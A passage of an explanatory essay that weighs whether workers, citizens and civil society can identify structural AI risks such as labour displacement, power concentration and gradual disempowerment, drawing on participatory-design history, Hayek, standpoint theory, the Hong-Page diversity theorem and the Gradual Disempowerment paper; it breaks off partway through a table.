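# Can workers, citizens and civil society identify structural AI risks such as power concentration and disempowerment?

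## What structural AI risks are, and what is claimed for participation

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) arise from the way the technology changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, even if no system malfunctions and nobody uses one maliciously. Entry-level work is an example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, cites several studies of the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that employment of early-career workers in these occupations has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. If AI is the cause, employers are hiring fewer juniors because software does some of their tasks. Together, these ordinary decisions could leave young people with less bargaining power and without the jobs in which they would have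 learned a profession. The report also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, so the change may stay small.

People live through changes like this one before anybody measures them, so some researchers, unions and campaigners want *affected groups* to help find structural risks. These groups are workers, citizens and the organisations that represent them, such as trade unions and civil liberties groups, but not AI developers, officials or academic experts. *Participation* means any arrangement in which affected groups help find, judge or make decisions about AI risks. If these groups are relatively good at spotting structural risks, participation would be a natural part of guarding against one class of AI catastrophe.

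### Accidents, misuse and structure

The term "structural AI risks" goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, for instance to make a deepfake for a phishing attack. Accidents cover systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the person who did the harm or the system that failed.

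Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway network before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to widen the war even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the example to argue that, in many situations, changing the behaviour of one careless engineer or one malicious user would barely change the level of risk. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep after an avalanche than what set it off.

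Existing structures also shape AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. At the time, they also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

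The Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause, and most real cases mix malice, incompetence and incentives. Some people distinguish accidents from structural risks by whether anyone is to blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took "accident" to imply that somebody should have dealt with the problem, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, and "structural" to imply that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Justin's Effective Altruism Forum post *What we're missing* likewise defines structural risk as harm from an accumulation of events for which no single actor is to blame. His example is petroleum, whose ordinary use led to rising seas, belligerent petrostates and polluted city air. Having no one to blame makes such risks hard to detect, because incident reports and audits usually start from something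 that went wrong.

The related term *systemic risk* refers to the scale of a harm, while *structural* refers to its cause. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) follows the European Union's AI Act and counts any large-scale threat to a whole society or economy as systemic, so its 13 categories include rogue AI and warfare as well as power, economy and governance. The 86 academic works it draws on mostly describe risks that accumulate and rarely have a single source.

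### From lost jobs to concentrated power

Five kinds of structural change concern workers and citizens most directly. *Labour displacement* occurs when firms use AI for tasks that people used to do. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) treats it as a matter of power as well as income, because if a few firms own the systems that replace workers, society comes to depend on companies it has little control over. *Bargaining power* is the ability to get better terms because the other side needs your work, consent or business. An employer who can do without a worker has less reason to raise her pay or respond to her complaints.

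*Surveillance* spreads as AI makes personal data easier to collect and use. At work it often comes with *algorithmic management*, software that monitors or disciplines workers, or sets their pay, schedules or targets. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), democratic as well as authoritarian governments have been investing in AI surveillance.

*Institutional capture* means that a public body or oversight process comes to serve the interests it should check. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes one way this can happen: the firms with the most influence over AI also shape how policymakers and the public talk about it, and they have strong incentives to resist environmental regulation. *Power concentration* means that AI gives a few people, firms or states a growing share of economic, political or military power.

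Some researchers fear that such changes add up to *gradual disempowerment*, a possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Situational disempowerment* is an individual's loss, in a given situation, of accurate beliefs, authentic value judgments or actions that fit their values. Someone who lets a chatbot settle a family quarrel may suffer this loss without any change in human influence over the state.

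Most of these harms fall well short of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts rated risks anonymously over several rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. The study defined catastrophe with examples such as more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion US dollars, or intangible harm such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The 272 experts placed power centralisation among the five most severe of 24 risks over the next five years. Even assuming pragmatic precautions, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% both for power centralisation and for the combined category of inequality and unemployment.

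These figures summarise opinion, and the thresholds are uneven. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. A hundred billion dollars is well under one per cent of annual US output, so a bad spell of unemployment could cross that threshold and leave every institution intact. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which concentrated power establishes catastrophe only if one can also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. On that view, a structural risk is catastrophic when it threatens civilisational-scale harm that the usual correctives, such as elections, courts, competition or strikes, can no longer undo.

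### Finding a risk before measuring it

Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into four components: identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. *Risk identification* means finding and describing what could go wrong, before anyone estimates how likely or severe it is. A person may be good at identifying risks but poor at estimating their likelihood or severity. For example, a warehouse worker can describe exactly how a new scheduling system penalises toilet breaks without knowing how many warehouses use it.

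Nobody estimates a risk that nobody has named, and companies have left at least one large gap in the risks they name. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that none of the companies in its sample acknowledged power centralisation, although JPMorgan Chase, IBM and Fortinet all mentioned job displacement. Incentives may partly explain this. Bengio and colleagues observe that private firms have less reason to invest in preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. According to *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, biases in experts' judgement may also narrow the harms they consider. But the experts in the Delphi study ranked power centralisation near the top, so its absence from corporate documents is not evidence that experts have overlooked it.

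Those experts also judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governance bodies the most responsible for dealing with them. Participation is one proposal for connecting these two groups.

### Forms of participation

Participatory design of technology began in Scandinavia in the 1970s. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes how trade unions there, fearing that computers would replace skilled workers or make their jobs less skilled, set up joint projects with researchers. Designers learned how people actually worked, workers learned what the technology could do, and together they looked for alternatives in which the computer was a tool under the worker's control. The worry behind these projects was structural, and their answer was to give workers a share in the decision, on the ground that they had a democratic right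 to one.

Today's forms of participation differ most in whether anyone has to respond. In *union bargaining*, a union negotiates terms with an employer and can threaten to strike. The research institute Data & Society (2023) noted that fear of displacement by generative AI contributed to the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors. In *consultation*, decision-makers gather people's views but still make the decision themselves. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, advises employers to treat workers as experts and to collect their feedback through several channels, but an employer may ignore that feedback.

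In *workshops*, a small group does an *elicitation exercise*, a structured task, such as writing scenarios or playing a card game, that draws out the risks participants foresee. Organisations often cannot assemble a representative group of users, regulators and marginalised people, according to *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026). *Public complaints* go to a regulator, a company or an incident database, usually after the harm has occurred. *Litigation* puts a dispute before a court, which can order a party to disclose documents or change its conduct. Litigation is slow and generally needs a claimant with a definite injury, and structural harm may not cause one.

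Data & Society also repeats a warning about "participation washing", in which inviting people to take part hides harmful conditions without changing them. Elmqvist and colleagues accept a further limit, that no community process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale to training foundation models, the large models on which many other AI products are built. They therefore aim participation mainly at those products, but much of the concern about power concentration is about the firms that train the foundation models.

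Most organisations that issue official guidance still expect stakeholder involvement to help anticipate risks. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 non-commercial organisations and found this expectation among 22 of the organisations. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners. Only 4% had involved the general public in the system they described, though 28% said that it affected the public. Practitioners mostly involved stakeholders to fit the product to its customers, and those interviewed said this happened late, after management had decided what the system was for. Most survey respondents came from a paid online panel, so the percentages are rough, but practice clearly differs widely from the guidance.

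The *International AI Safety Report* treats participation as one tool among many. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list users and impacted communities alongside domain experts as sources of insight into likely risks, and they mention emerging guidelines for participatory AI. The 2025 edition discusses participation more fully. It describes participatory approaches as especially helpful for identifying "higher-priority risks to users", and gives the example of crowd audits, in which everyday users search together for harms in a product. The same section discusses a chatbot that invents a polling station when a voter asks where to vote. The voter can point to when and where that failure happened, which isn't possible with a slow loss of bargaining power. The 2025 edition also calls for diverse perspectives on long-run effects, such as those on labour markets, but acknowledges that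 confounding factors make it difficult to attribute a trend to any single cause.

### The claim in three strengths

Arguments for participation tend to run together three claims that need very different evidence.

The most modest claim is that affected groups notice local changes early. According to TechEquity's *Take the mic* (2025), workers are among the first to experience technologies that can monitor them and suppress their ability to organise. *Out of office*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, goes further and describes workers as "often the first to see" where AI systems erode skill or move authority from people to software. Neither text measures who saw what first, and a person can experience a change for a long time before recognising it.

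*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) extends the argument from workers to AI users in general. It presents software that sorts large numbers of social media posts about AI by the harms they describe. The method can detect a new harm as soon as people write about it, whereas experts may take months or years to revise a taxonomy. But it still has to wait until people choose to post, and they can post only about harms they have noticed and connected with AI.

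A stronger claim is that affected groups recognise many local changes as parts of one shift in power. Some union warnings describe such a shift. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has warned that AI could deepen inequality and weaken collective bargaining, according to the labour-movement website Union Label. But a federation's staff can draw on much more than its members' experience, and unions have an interest in presenting bargaining as under threat. The pattern also may not be obvious from inside a job. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) stresses how hard it is to observe indirect harms or foresee their effects. It proposes design sessions to help AI workers, a relatively privileged group, connect their work with its structural consequences, which suggests that they don't reliably see the connection unaided.

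No author appears to make the strongest claim in print, which is that affected groups identify the catastrophic outcomes structural risks could lead to. The closest is *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), which ties power concentration to catastrophic risk and recommends that people who produce information bargain over it collectively. It presents bargaining as a remedy for a danger researchers have already described, and does not rely on the bargainers to discover that danger. The full thesis, that workers, citizens and civil society are relatively good at identifying structural risks, including catastrophic ones, therefore combines narrower arguments by different people.

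"Relatively good" is also ambiguous. It may mean better than experts, or it may refer to *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other useful work to do it than anyone else would, even if someone else would do it better. A specialist in biological weapons might describe job loss more precisely than a call-centre worker could, but society might still be better off if the specialist kept doing her usual work.

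### Four tests for a warning

People may notice a change without seeing where it leads, or see where it leads and fail to make anyone act. Getting others to act depends more on their power than on their foresight. Four tests apply to the foresight: whether the warning was early, was accurate, added to what experts knew, and concerned a catastrophic outcome. Suppose an association of translators had warned in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, that its members would soon lose commissions to AI.

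A warning is early if it comes before statistics or published research record the change, and while there is still time to respond. Timing matters because, according to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, institutions may already be deeply damaged by the time displacement shows in tax receipts or political anger.

A warning's accuracy depends on what happened afterwards. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite found that demand for freelance work in substitutable skills, such as writing and translation, dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, so the translators would have been right, though not if they had forecast mass unemployment by 2025. Any measure of accuracy has to count false alarms, because a group that warns of everything will be right about something. A sound observation can also lead to a mistaken forecast. Justin gives the example of the Victorian economist William Stanley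 Jevons, who saw how heavily Britain relied on coal and worried that the coal would run out, but did not foresee what burning fossil fuels would do to the climate.

The translators would have added to expert knowledge only if they had told economists something the economists had not already published, perhaps that agencies were cutting rates for correcting machine output. Agreement with experts would still be useful confirmation, but it would not show that participation finds risks that other methods miss.

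The hardest test is whether a warning is relevant to catastrophe. Losing commissions seriously harms translators but does not threaten civilisation. A warning about those losses would pass only if it helped explain how similar losses across many occupations could lead people to lose influence they could not regain.

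## Theoretical arguments for and against an advantage

Theory can suggest which of these tests the affected groups are likely to pass. Four arguments favour these groups: workers know things that never reach the statistics, people with little power notice things that powerful people can ignore, varied groups search more widely than uniform ones, and people who stand to lose power have a reason to watch for that loss. Most of this theory concerns markets, science or democracy and predates modern AI, so applying it to structural risk takes some work.

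### Knowledge on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy runs on. He accepted that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but thought people neglected "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". He believed almost everybody knows something useful of this kind that nobody else does. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities won't last.

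Hayek added that such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in ways that may matter. He also complained that economists who watch totals underrate the constant small changes in their parts, because the totals are much more stable. Suppose a translation agency starts paying its translators a lower rate to correct machine output. If this happened to thousands of translators, they would still count as employed, so researchers studying overall employment could correctly report no effect while the translators' position got steadily worse. If Hayek is right, affected groups therefore have a good chance of noticing such changes early.

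Hayek also saw that the "man on the spot" knows his own surroundings but not how they fit into the wider economy, which is the main difficulty. In a market, prices make up for this. In his example, when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and its users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. To warn about a structural risk, however, people need to know the cause. A translator has to know whether her rate fell because of AI, a recession or a new competitor, and whether the same is happening in other trades. Prices also do not measure how much influence workers in general have lost.

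A defender of local knowledge can answer that people compare what they see. Hayek thought markets worked because people's limited fields of vision overlapped, and those of union members at forty agencies would overlap a lot. But then much of the advantage comes from collecting and comparing reports, which a university could also do if it asked the right people. Hayek's remedy was to leave decisions to those with local knowledge, or at least to make decisions with their active cooperation. His argument therefore supports giving translators a say in how agencies use AI more than it supports asking them to fill in a central risk register.

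### The view from below

Standpoint theory holds that a person's social position affects what she can know. A servant has to understand her employer to keep her job, while the employer doesn't need to understand the servant. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), the philosopher Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of people at the bottom of a hierarchy, because doing so raises questions that don't occur to those at the top. She called this "strong objectivity" because it exposes the researchers' own assumptions to scrutiny as well as their evidence.

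A manager who buys software to schedule home carers' visits, for example, sees the number of visits per day go up. The carer sees that too, but she also knows that she has lost the ten minutes in which she used to notice that a client had stopped eating. Because she does the work, she knows something about what the efficiency gain consists of and who is worse off because of it.

Critics object that people in the same position often disagree, and that many accept the prevailing account of their situation. Harding replied that people achieve a standpoint through collective struggle and study, rather than gaining it automatically from their position, and that outsiders can learn to start their thinking from other people's lives. This reply limits the claim about participation, because the advantage would then belong to organised, well-informed groups more than to a random sample of workers,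 and a good sociologist could share it.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes a harder problem, which she calls hermeneutical injustice. Some people cannot make sense of their own experience because their society has no concept for it, and it lacks the concept partly because people like them had little share in making its concepts. Her central example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor repeatedly molested her. When Wood applied for unemployment benefit, she could not find words for why she had left and cited personal reasons, and the authorities rejected her claim. She then met other women with similar stories, and together they named what had happened to them "sexual harassment".

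Wood knew that something was badly wrong, but an employee whose opinion counts for slightly less each year may not notice, or may blame her manager or herself. Researchers, rather than workers, coined the phrase "gradual disempowerment". Still, Wood and the other women found their concept by talking to one another. This suggests that participation may help with Fricker's problem by letting people develop the concepts they lack. They would need time together before anyone asked them to list risks, which a questionnaire that each worker fills in alone would not provide.

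Even a group with the right concepts may fail to communicate them. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) discusses Gaile Pohlhaus's work on committees that invite people for their perspective and then apply standards of evidence that the perspective cannot meet. In one case, people of colour who spoke about microaggressions had to justify why each incident was not a misunderstanding. Similarly, a risk register that requires each entry to list a date and a faulty system would exclude lost bargaining power.

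### Does diversity beat ability?

Lu Hong and Scott Page gave the argument from diversity a mathematical form in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They modelled a problem as a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and with a single best solution. A "problem solver" is a rule that starts from any solution and either moves to a better one or stays put. In a group, each solver starts from the solution where the previous one stopped, and the process ends when no solver can improve on the result.

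Hong and Page assumed that every solver sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution, that for any solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it, and that exactly one solver has the highest average score. They concluded that a large enough random group will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individual performers.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with a small example that has four possible solutions and three solvers.

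| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, and the other two solvers each reach about 0.69. But solver 1 gets stuck at b when it starts from a or b. Solver 2 can go from b to c, and solver 1 can then go from c to d, so the group always finds the best solution. A second copy of solver 1 would not help, because it would get stuck in the same place. If laboratory staff with similar training all stop at the same point in their search for hazards, a nurse or a shop steward might be able to continue it.

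The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who favours replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones, used this result to argue for democracy. In the passages Romaniega quotes, she reasons that nobody can tell in advance which problems a society will face, so nobody can tell whose way of thinking it will need. Including everyone on equal terms, in her view, secures the widest range of thinking. Her premise about uncertainty applies well to structural AI risks, since nobody knows which institutions will weaken first.

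The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem barely goes beyond its assumptions. Her example uses a die whose six faces represent six solvers, with solver 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every solver at least once, and a group containing all six always finds the best solution. Picking the fifty best performers from 10,000 throws, however, will almost certainly produce fifty copies of solver 1, which by assumption do no better than one copy. The comparison is therefore between all the solvers and a single imperfect one, so the group is bound to win. Real experts don't duplicate one another like this. Thompson noted that ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, which ten people probably wouldn't do.

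Thompson also found an error in the theorem, which fails if two solutions can have the same value, because solvers may then move back and forth between them without improving anything. An extra assumption fixes this.

Hong and Page had supported their theorem with a computer simulation, in which ten solvers picked at random from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but disputed that diversity caused it. If it had, she argued, the most diverse groups should have done best. She built groups of ten with the maximum diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness itself, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search.

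*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends Hong and Page. It calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and says they show a lack of appreciation for how social scientists use mathematics, though it welcomes her point about randomness. A theorem that follows easily from its assumptions can be useful if it shows which conditions to look for, but its application then depends on whether those conditions hold. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

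Two of the model's conditions look doubtful for structural risk. The first, as Romaniega points out, is that every solver must rank the solutions in the same way, but political disagreement is often about the ranking. Cheap translation, for example, benefits the agency and harms the translator. The second is that somebody can always improve on an incomplete answer, but in Fricker's example nobody could for a long time. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem, "ability trumps diversity", from similar assumptions, without claiming that it describes society. The theorem shows that the choice of assumptions determines whether diversity or ability comes out ahead.

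Diversity in the 2004 study meant differences in how people represent and approach a problem, not necessarily differences in race, gender, age or life experience, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*. A panel that mirrors the population might therefore still think alike. The value of diversity also depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating a quantity, and ability mattered more for solving hard technical problems.

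A simpler argument for diversity still holds. A group looking for risks doesn't have to agree on one answer, so it can keep every hazard that any member names. Adding someone with a different outlook can add hazards to the list without removing any. But somebody still has to read the list, and a longer one will probably contain more false alarms.

### When a thousand people make the same mistake

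Numbers alone don't add much if people go wrong together. Suppose n judges each estimate how much bargaining power an occupation has lost, and take the average. Each judge's error has variance s², a measure of how widely it scatters. The correlation between any two judges' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

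The second term shrinks as more judges join, but the first does not. With s² = 1 and r = 0.3, the average of a thousand judges' estimates has a variance of about 0.30, compared with 0.10 for ten independent judges. At this correlation, adding more judges cannot bring the variance below 0.30, so a crowd of any size does worse than four independent judges, whose average has a variance of 0.25.

Workers' errors may correlate because they read the same news, heard the same presentation from management or asked the same chatbot. Experts share textbooks and funders, so their errors may correlate too. On these figures, the best case for participation is combining workers with experts. If the average estimates of a large group of workers and a large group of experts each have a variance of 0.30, and the two groups' errors are unrelated, giving the groups equal weight reduces the variance to 0.15.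 Adding another thousand workers instead would barely reduce it. However, the formula covers only variance. If everyone, expert or not, underestimates slow change by the same amount, averaging does not reduce that error.

Independence also matters for noticing a hazard. If each of fifty workers has a one-in-ten chance of spotting a change, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one spots it is over 99%. If spotting it depends entirely on a concept or undisclosed fact that either all of them have or none has, the probability is still 10%.

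### Who has a reason to look?

People also differ in how hard they look for structural risks. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* draws on international political economy, which studies how states and large companies share power, to argue that governments often gain from relying on powerful firms and so have weak incentives to constrain them. It cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described how the United States preferred to privatise internet technology and exploit it for national power rather than cooperate with other states on regulation. An official whose government wants strong AI companies has little reason to look for the power those companies are accumulating, and the companies have even less. Workers and citizens would bear the loss, so on this argument they are the most likely to look for such risks.

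People who have a reason to look for risks also have a reason to exaggerate them and to look mainly for their own losses. A drivers' union, for example, may quickly notice software that cuts drivers' pay but take longer to notice software that helps its members by shutting out newcomers. This bias does less damage when identifying risks than when estimating their size, because a union can name a risk and let others estimate how large it is, provided they have the time and independence to do so. Courts divide the work similarly, with each side searching for evidence in its own favour and someone else deciding the verdict.

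A more serious obstacle is that each person may have too little at stake to investigate. Suppose pay-setting software costs each of 100,000 drivers £20 a year. Its owner gains £2 million and can afford lawyers to defend it, while no driver would spend a week proving that she had lost £20. A union can overcome this by pooling the cost of an investigation, which is another reason to expect more from organisations than from individuals. People may also be content with the exchange. Someone who is glad to let an AI system handle her dealings with the tax office does not want to find out that she is becoming dependent on it. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for losses that hurt immediately and weaker for gradual disempowerment, which might be comfortable for years.

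### Comparative advantage in numbers

A comparative advantage requires little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each figure is the number of hazards that a workers' panel or a laboratory's safety team could find in a month spent entirely on one type of hazard.

| | Structural hazards | Technical hazards | Technical hazards given up for each structural one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' panel | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
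| Laboratory team | 8 | 16 | 2 |

The team is better at finding both structural and technical hazards. But it gives up finding two technical hazards for each structural one it finds, while the panel gives up only a sixth of one. The panel therefore has the comparative advantage in finding structural hazards.

If the panel and the team each split their month evenly between structural and technical hazards, together they find 7 structural and 8.5 technical ones. If the panel instead works only on structural hazards, it finds 6. The team can then find one more structural hazard in an eighth of its month and 14 technical ones in the rest. With this division of labour, the two groups find 5.5 more technical hazards and the same number of structural ones, provided they don't keep finding the same things.

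The panel would keep its comparative advantage even if it found very few structural hazards. If it found just one a month, it would give up finding one technical hazard for each structural hazard, while the team would give up two. Almost anyone who is bad at technical safety work has a comparative advantage over a laboratory in something else. The claim is therefore easy to defend but rather weak, because it doesn't show that the panel finds enough to justify its cost.

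The comparison also leaves out other groups that could look for structural hazards. Suppose labour economists could find either 12 structural hazards or 1 technical hazard in a month. They would give up only a twelfth of a technical hazard for each structural one, so they would have the comparative advantage instead of the workers. And most workers who sat on a panel would be giving up time for their job, family or rest, rather than time for technical safety work.

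### The case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the case for doing so is weak, and that wider participation duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in a way that creates injustice. He also thinks it leads to moral oversights of its own and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt it. He would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

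The first objection, as *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reports it, starts from the claim that participation needs a justification because it takes money and time and may even lead to worse judgements. A system might justify participation by coercing people, pervading their lives or drawing them into a scheme of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI does none of these things by itself. When a court uses an algorithm, the coercion comes from the court, which already answers to democratic institutions.

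Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive and that not everyone can take part, and they favour representative groups. But they reject separating the technology from the institutions around it. They argue that medicine, finance and the courts now depend on AI so heavily that citizens cannot opt out, which is a form of coercion even if no single application creates it. This argument is itself structural, and someone who assessed one system at a time would find little to object to in each.

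Wielinga and Buijsman respond to the charge of duplication with a hypothetical law that permits generative AI only if it watermarks its output. In the translators' case, voters would have had a say on watermarks through their representatives, but nobody would have decided democratically that agencies may replace translators with software. General laws leave many such choices to developers and employers.

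The objection about resources is the most relevant to identifying risks. Himmelreich writes that marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to organise effectively. The people with the most to report may therefore be the least able to take part, and a panel of people with time to spare will have gaps in its knowledge. Pohlhaus similarly argues that expecting excluded people to keep filling the gaps in an institution's knowledge is like expecting wheelchair users to become architects so that buildings will have ramps. Wielinga and Buijsman propose paying participants and focusing participation on the governance of AI, because taking part in design requires more work. They concede that some people who are too ill to work will also be too ill to take part, and that somebody will have to represent them in another way.

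Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation fails for a different reason. If a developer can decide whom to invite and which suggestions to ignore, participants depend on its goodwill. They propose that the law should place an independent party inside the design process to advise on whom to include and check what happens to participants' contributions. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and what they did about it, and participants could contest the result. They add that real control would include the power to refuse a system altogether. Existing legal rights to consultation mostly fall well short of that.

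Both replies from 2024 defend participation mainly as a matter of power and respect. Wielinga and Buijsman say explicitly that developers should listen to affected people even if this doesn't improve outcomes. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) also try to rebut eight sceptical arguments in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, though they grant that democratisation may have drawbacks. Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that workers or citizens are especially good at finding structural risks.

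Legal force could nevertheless affect how much they find. A worker has more reason to keep a record of small changes if someone has to respond to it, which would strengthen the incentive argument. But legal force would also make a seat on the panel worth capturing. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which defends public control of AI in cities, acknowledges that organised interests can take over participatory bodies and that local deliberation can reproduce exclusion. It answers the objection that citizens lack expertise by arguing that residents should have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those limits. Under that arrangement, residents judge the risks presented to them, but it is unclear who should look for risks that nobody has yet described.

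## Which steps towards disempowerment can be seen from outside

People can only report dangers that leave some trace, so the value of participation depends partly on what a structural catastrophe would look like while it was happening. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of one. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system tried to seize it. Some of the steps it describes would be obvious to the people living through them, but others would be visible only in national accounts or not visible at all.

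### Systems that need people

The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people tolerably well. *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that they also produce wars and pollution, but notes that there are now more people, who are richer and live longer. People keep these systems working for them partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. A firm pays wages because it needs work done, and workers influence what firms produce by spending those wages. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it can't ignore all of them at once.

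AI removes this need one task at a time. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may serve an institution's existing goals more effectively, including goals that already fit badly with what people want. For example, a media company that depends on attention could use AI to make its content more addictive.

Kulveit and colleagues compare states funded by AI to *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their income from oil or another natural resource. Such a government can pay its bills without taxing most of its citizens, so it has less reason to give them a say. A state that raised most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies would have similar incentives. This is a tendency at most, since Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Unlike an oil state, though, a state with sufficiently capable AI might not need people to police the streets or staff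 the ministries.

Failures in the economy, culture and the state can also reinforce one another. A company that saves money by replacing staff can spend some of it lobbying against a tax on automation and some on advertising that makes the replacement seem normal. Without the tax, the state can do less for the people who lost their jobs, and those people have less money to campaign. Kulveit and colleagues conclude, in the version of their paper published at a machine-learning conference in July 2025, that this process could lead to an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", which they count as an existential catastrophe.

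Disempowerment can be *relative* or *absolute*. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, although they may be getting richer. Suppose people direct 90 of the 100 pounds an economy spends, and AI systems direct the other 10. The economy then grows tenfold, and people direct 180 of the 1,000 pounds. They can buy twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%, so producers have much less reason to care what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

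### Would people notice?

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily". They mostly explain why coordination might fail. If people try to protect their jobs through the state, for example, companies that are growing richer can press the state to give way. This is a reason to expect warnings to fail even if a great many people give them.

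There are separate reasons to doubt that people would notice. Relative disempowerment feels like prosperity, at least on the figures above. 80,000 Hours points out that the first firms and politicians to adopt AI would benefit, as when a financial firm's trading system beats human traders, and that their competitors would then copy them. Signs that the systems were drifting away from human interests might appear only later. The people closest to the decision would therefore see it succeed, though the traders who lost their jobs would see it differently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where people may not detect a series of small losses of control until they have already ceded their authority.

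Noticing a loss of power may not be enough to prevent it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, recalled the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud also mentioned kings who ended up as figureheads. They are a less apt comparison for a quiet loss of power, because some of their losses were obvious to everyone, as when Charles I lost a civil war and was executed.

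CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced the concept of gradual disempowerment to a general readership around October 2026. This may help workers connect what they see with a larger pattern. But a worker who now warns of disempowerment may be repeating the news, so her warning is weaker evidence that workers can identify the risk themselves.

### What each change leaves behind

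Where a change takes place suggests who would come across it first.

| Channel | Trace | Who meets it first | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Lower rates, fewer junior posts, worse offers in pay talks | Workers, job applicants, union negotiators | Labour's share of national income |
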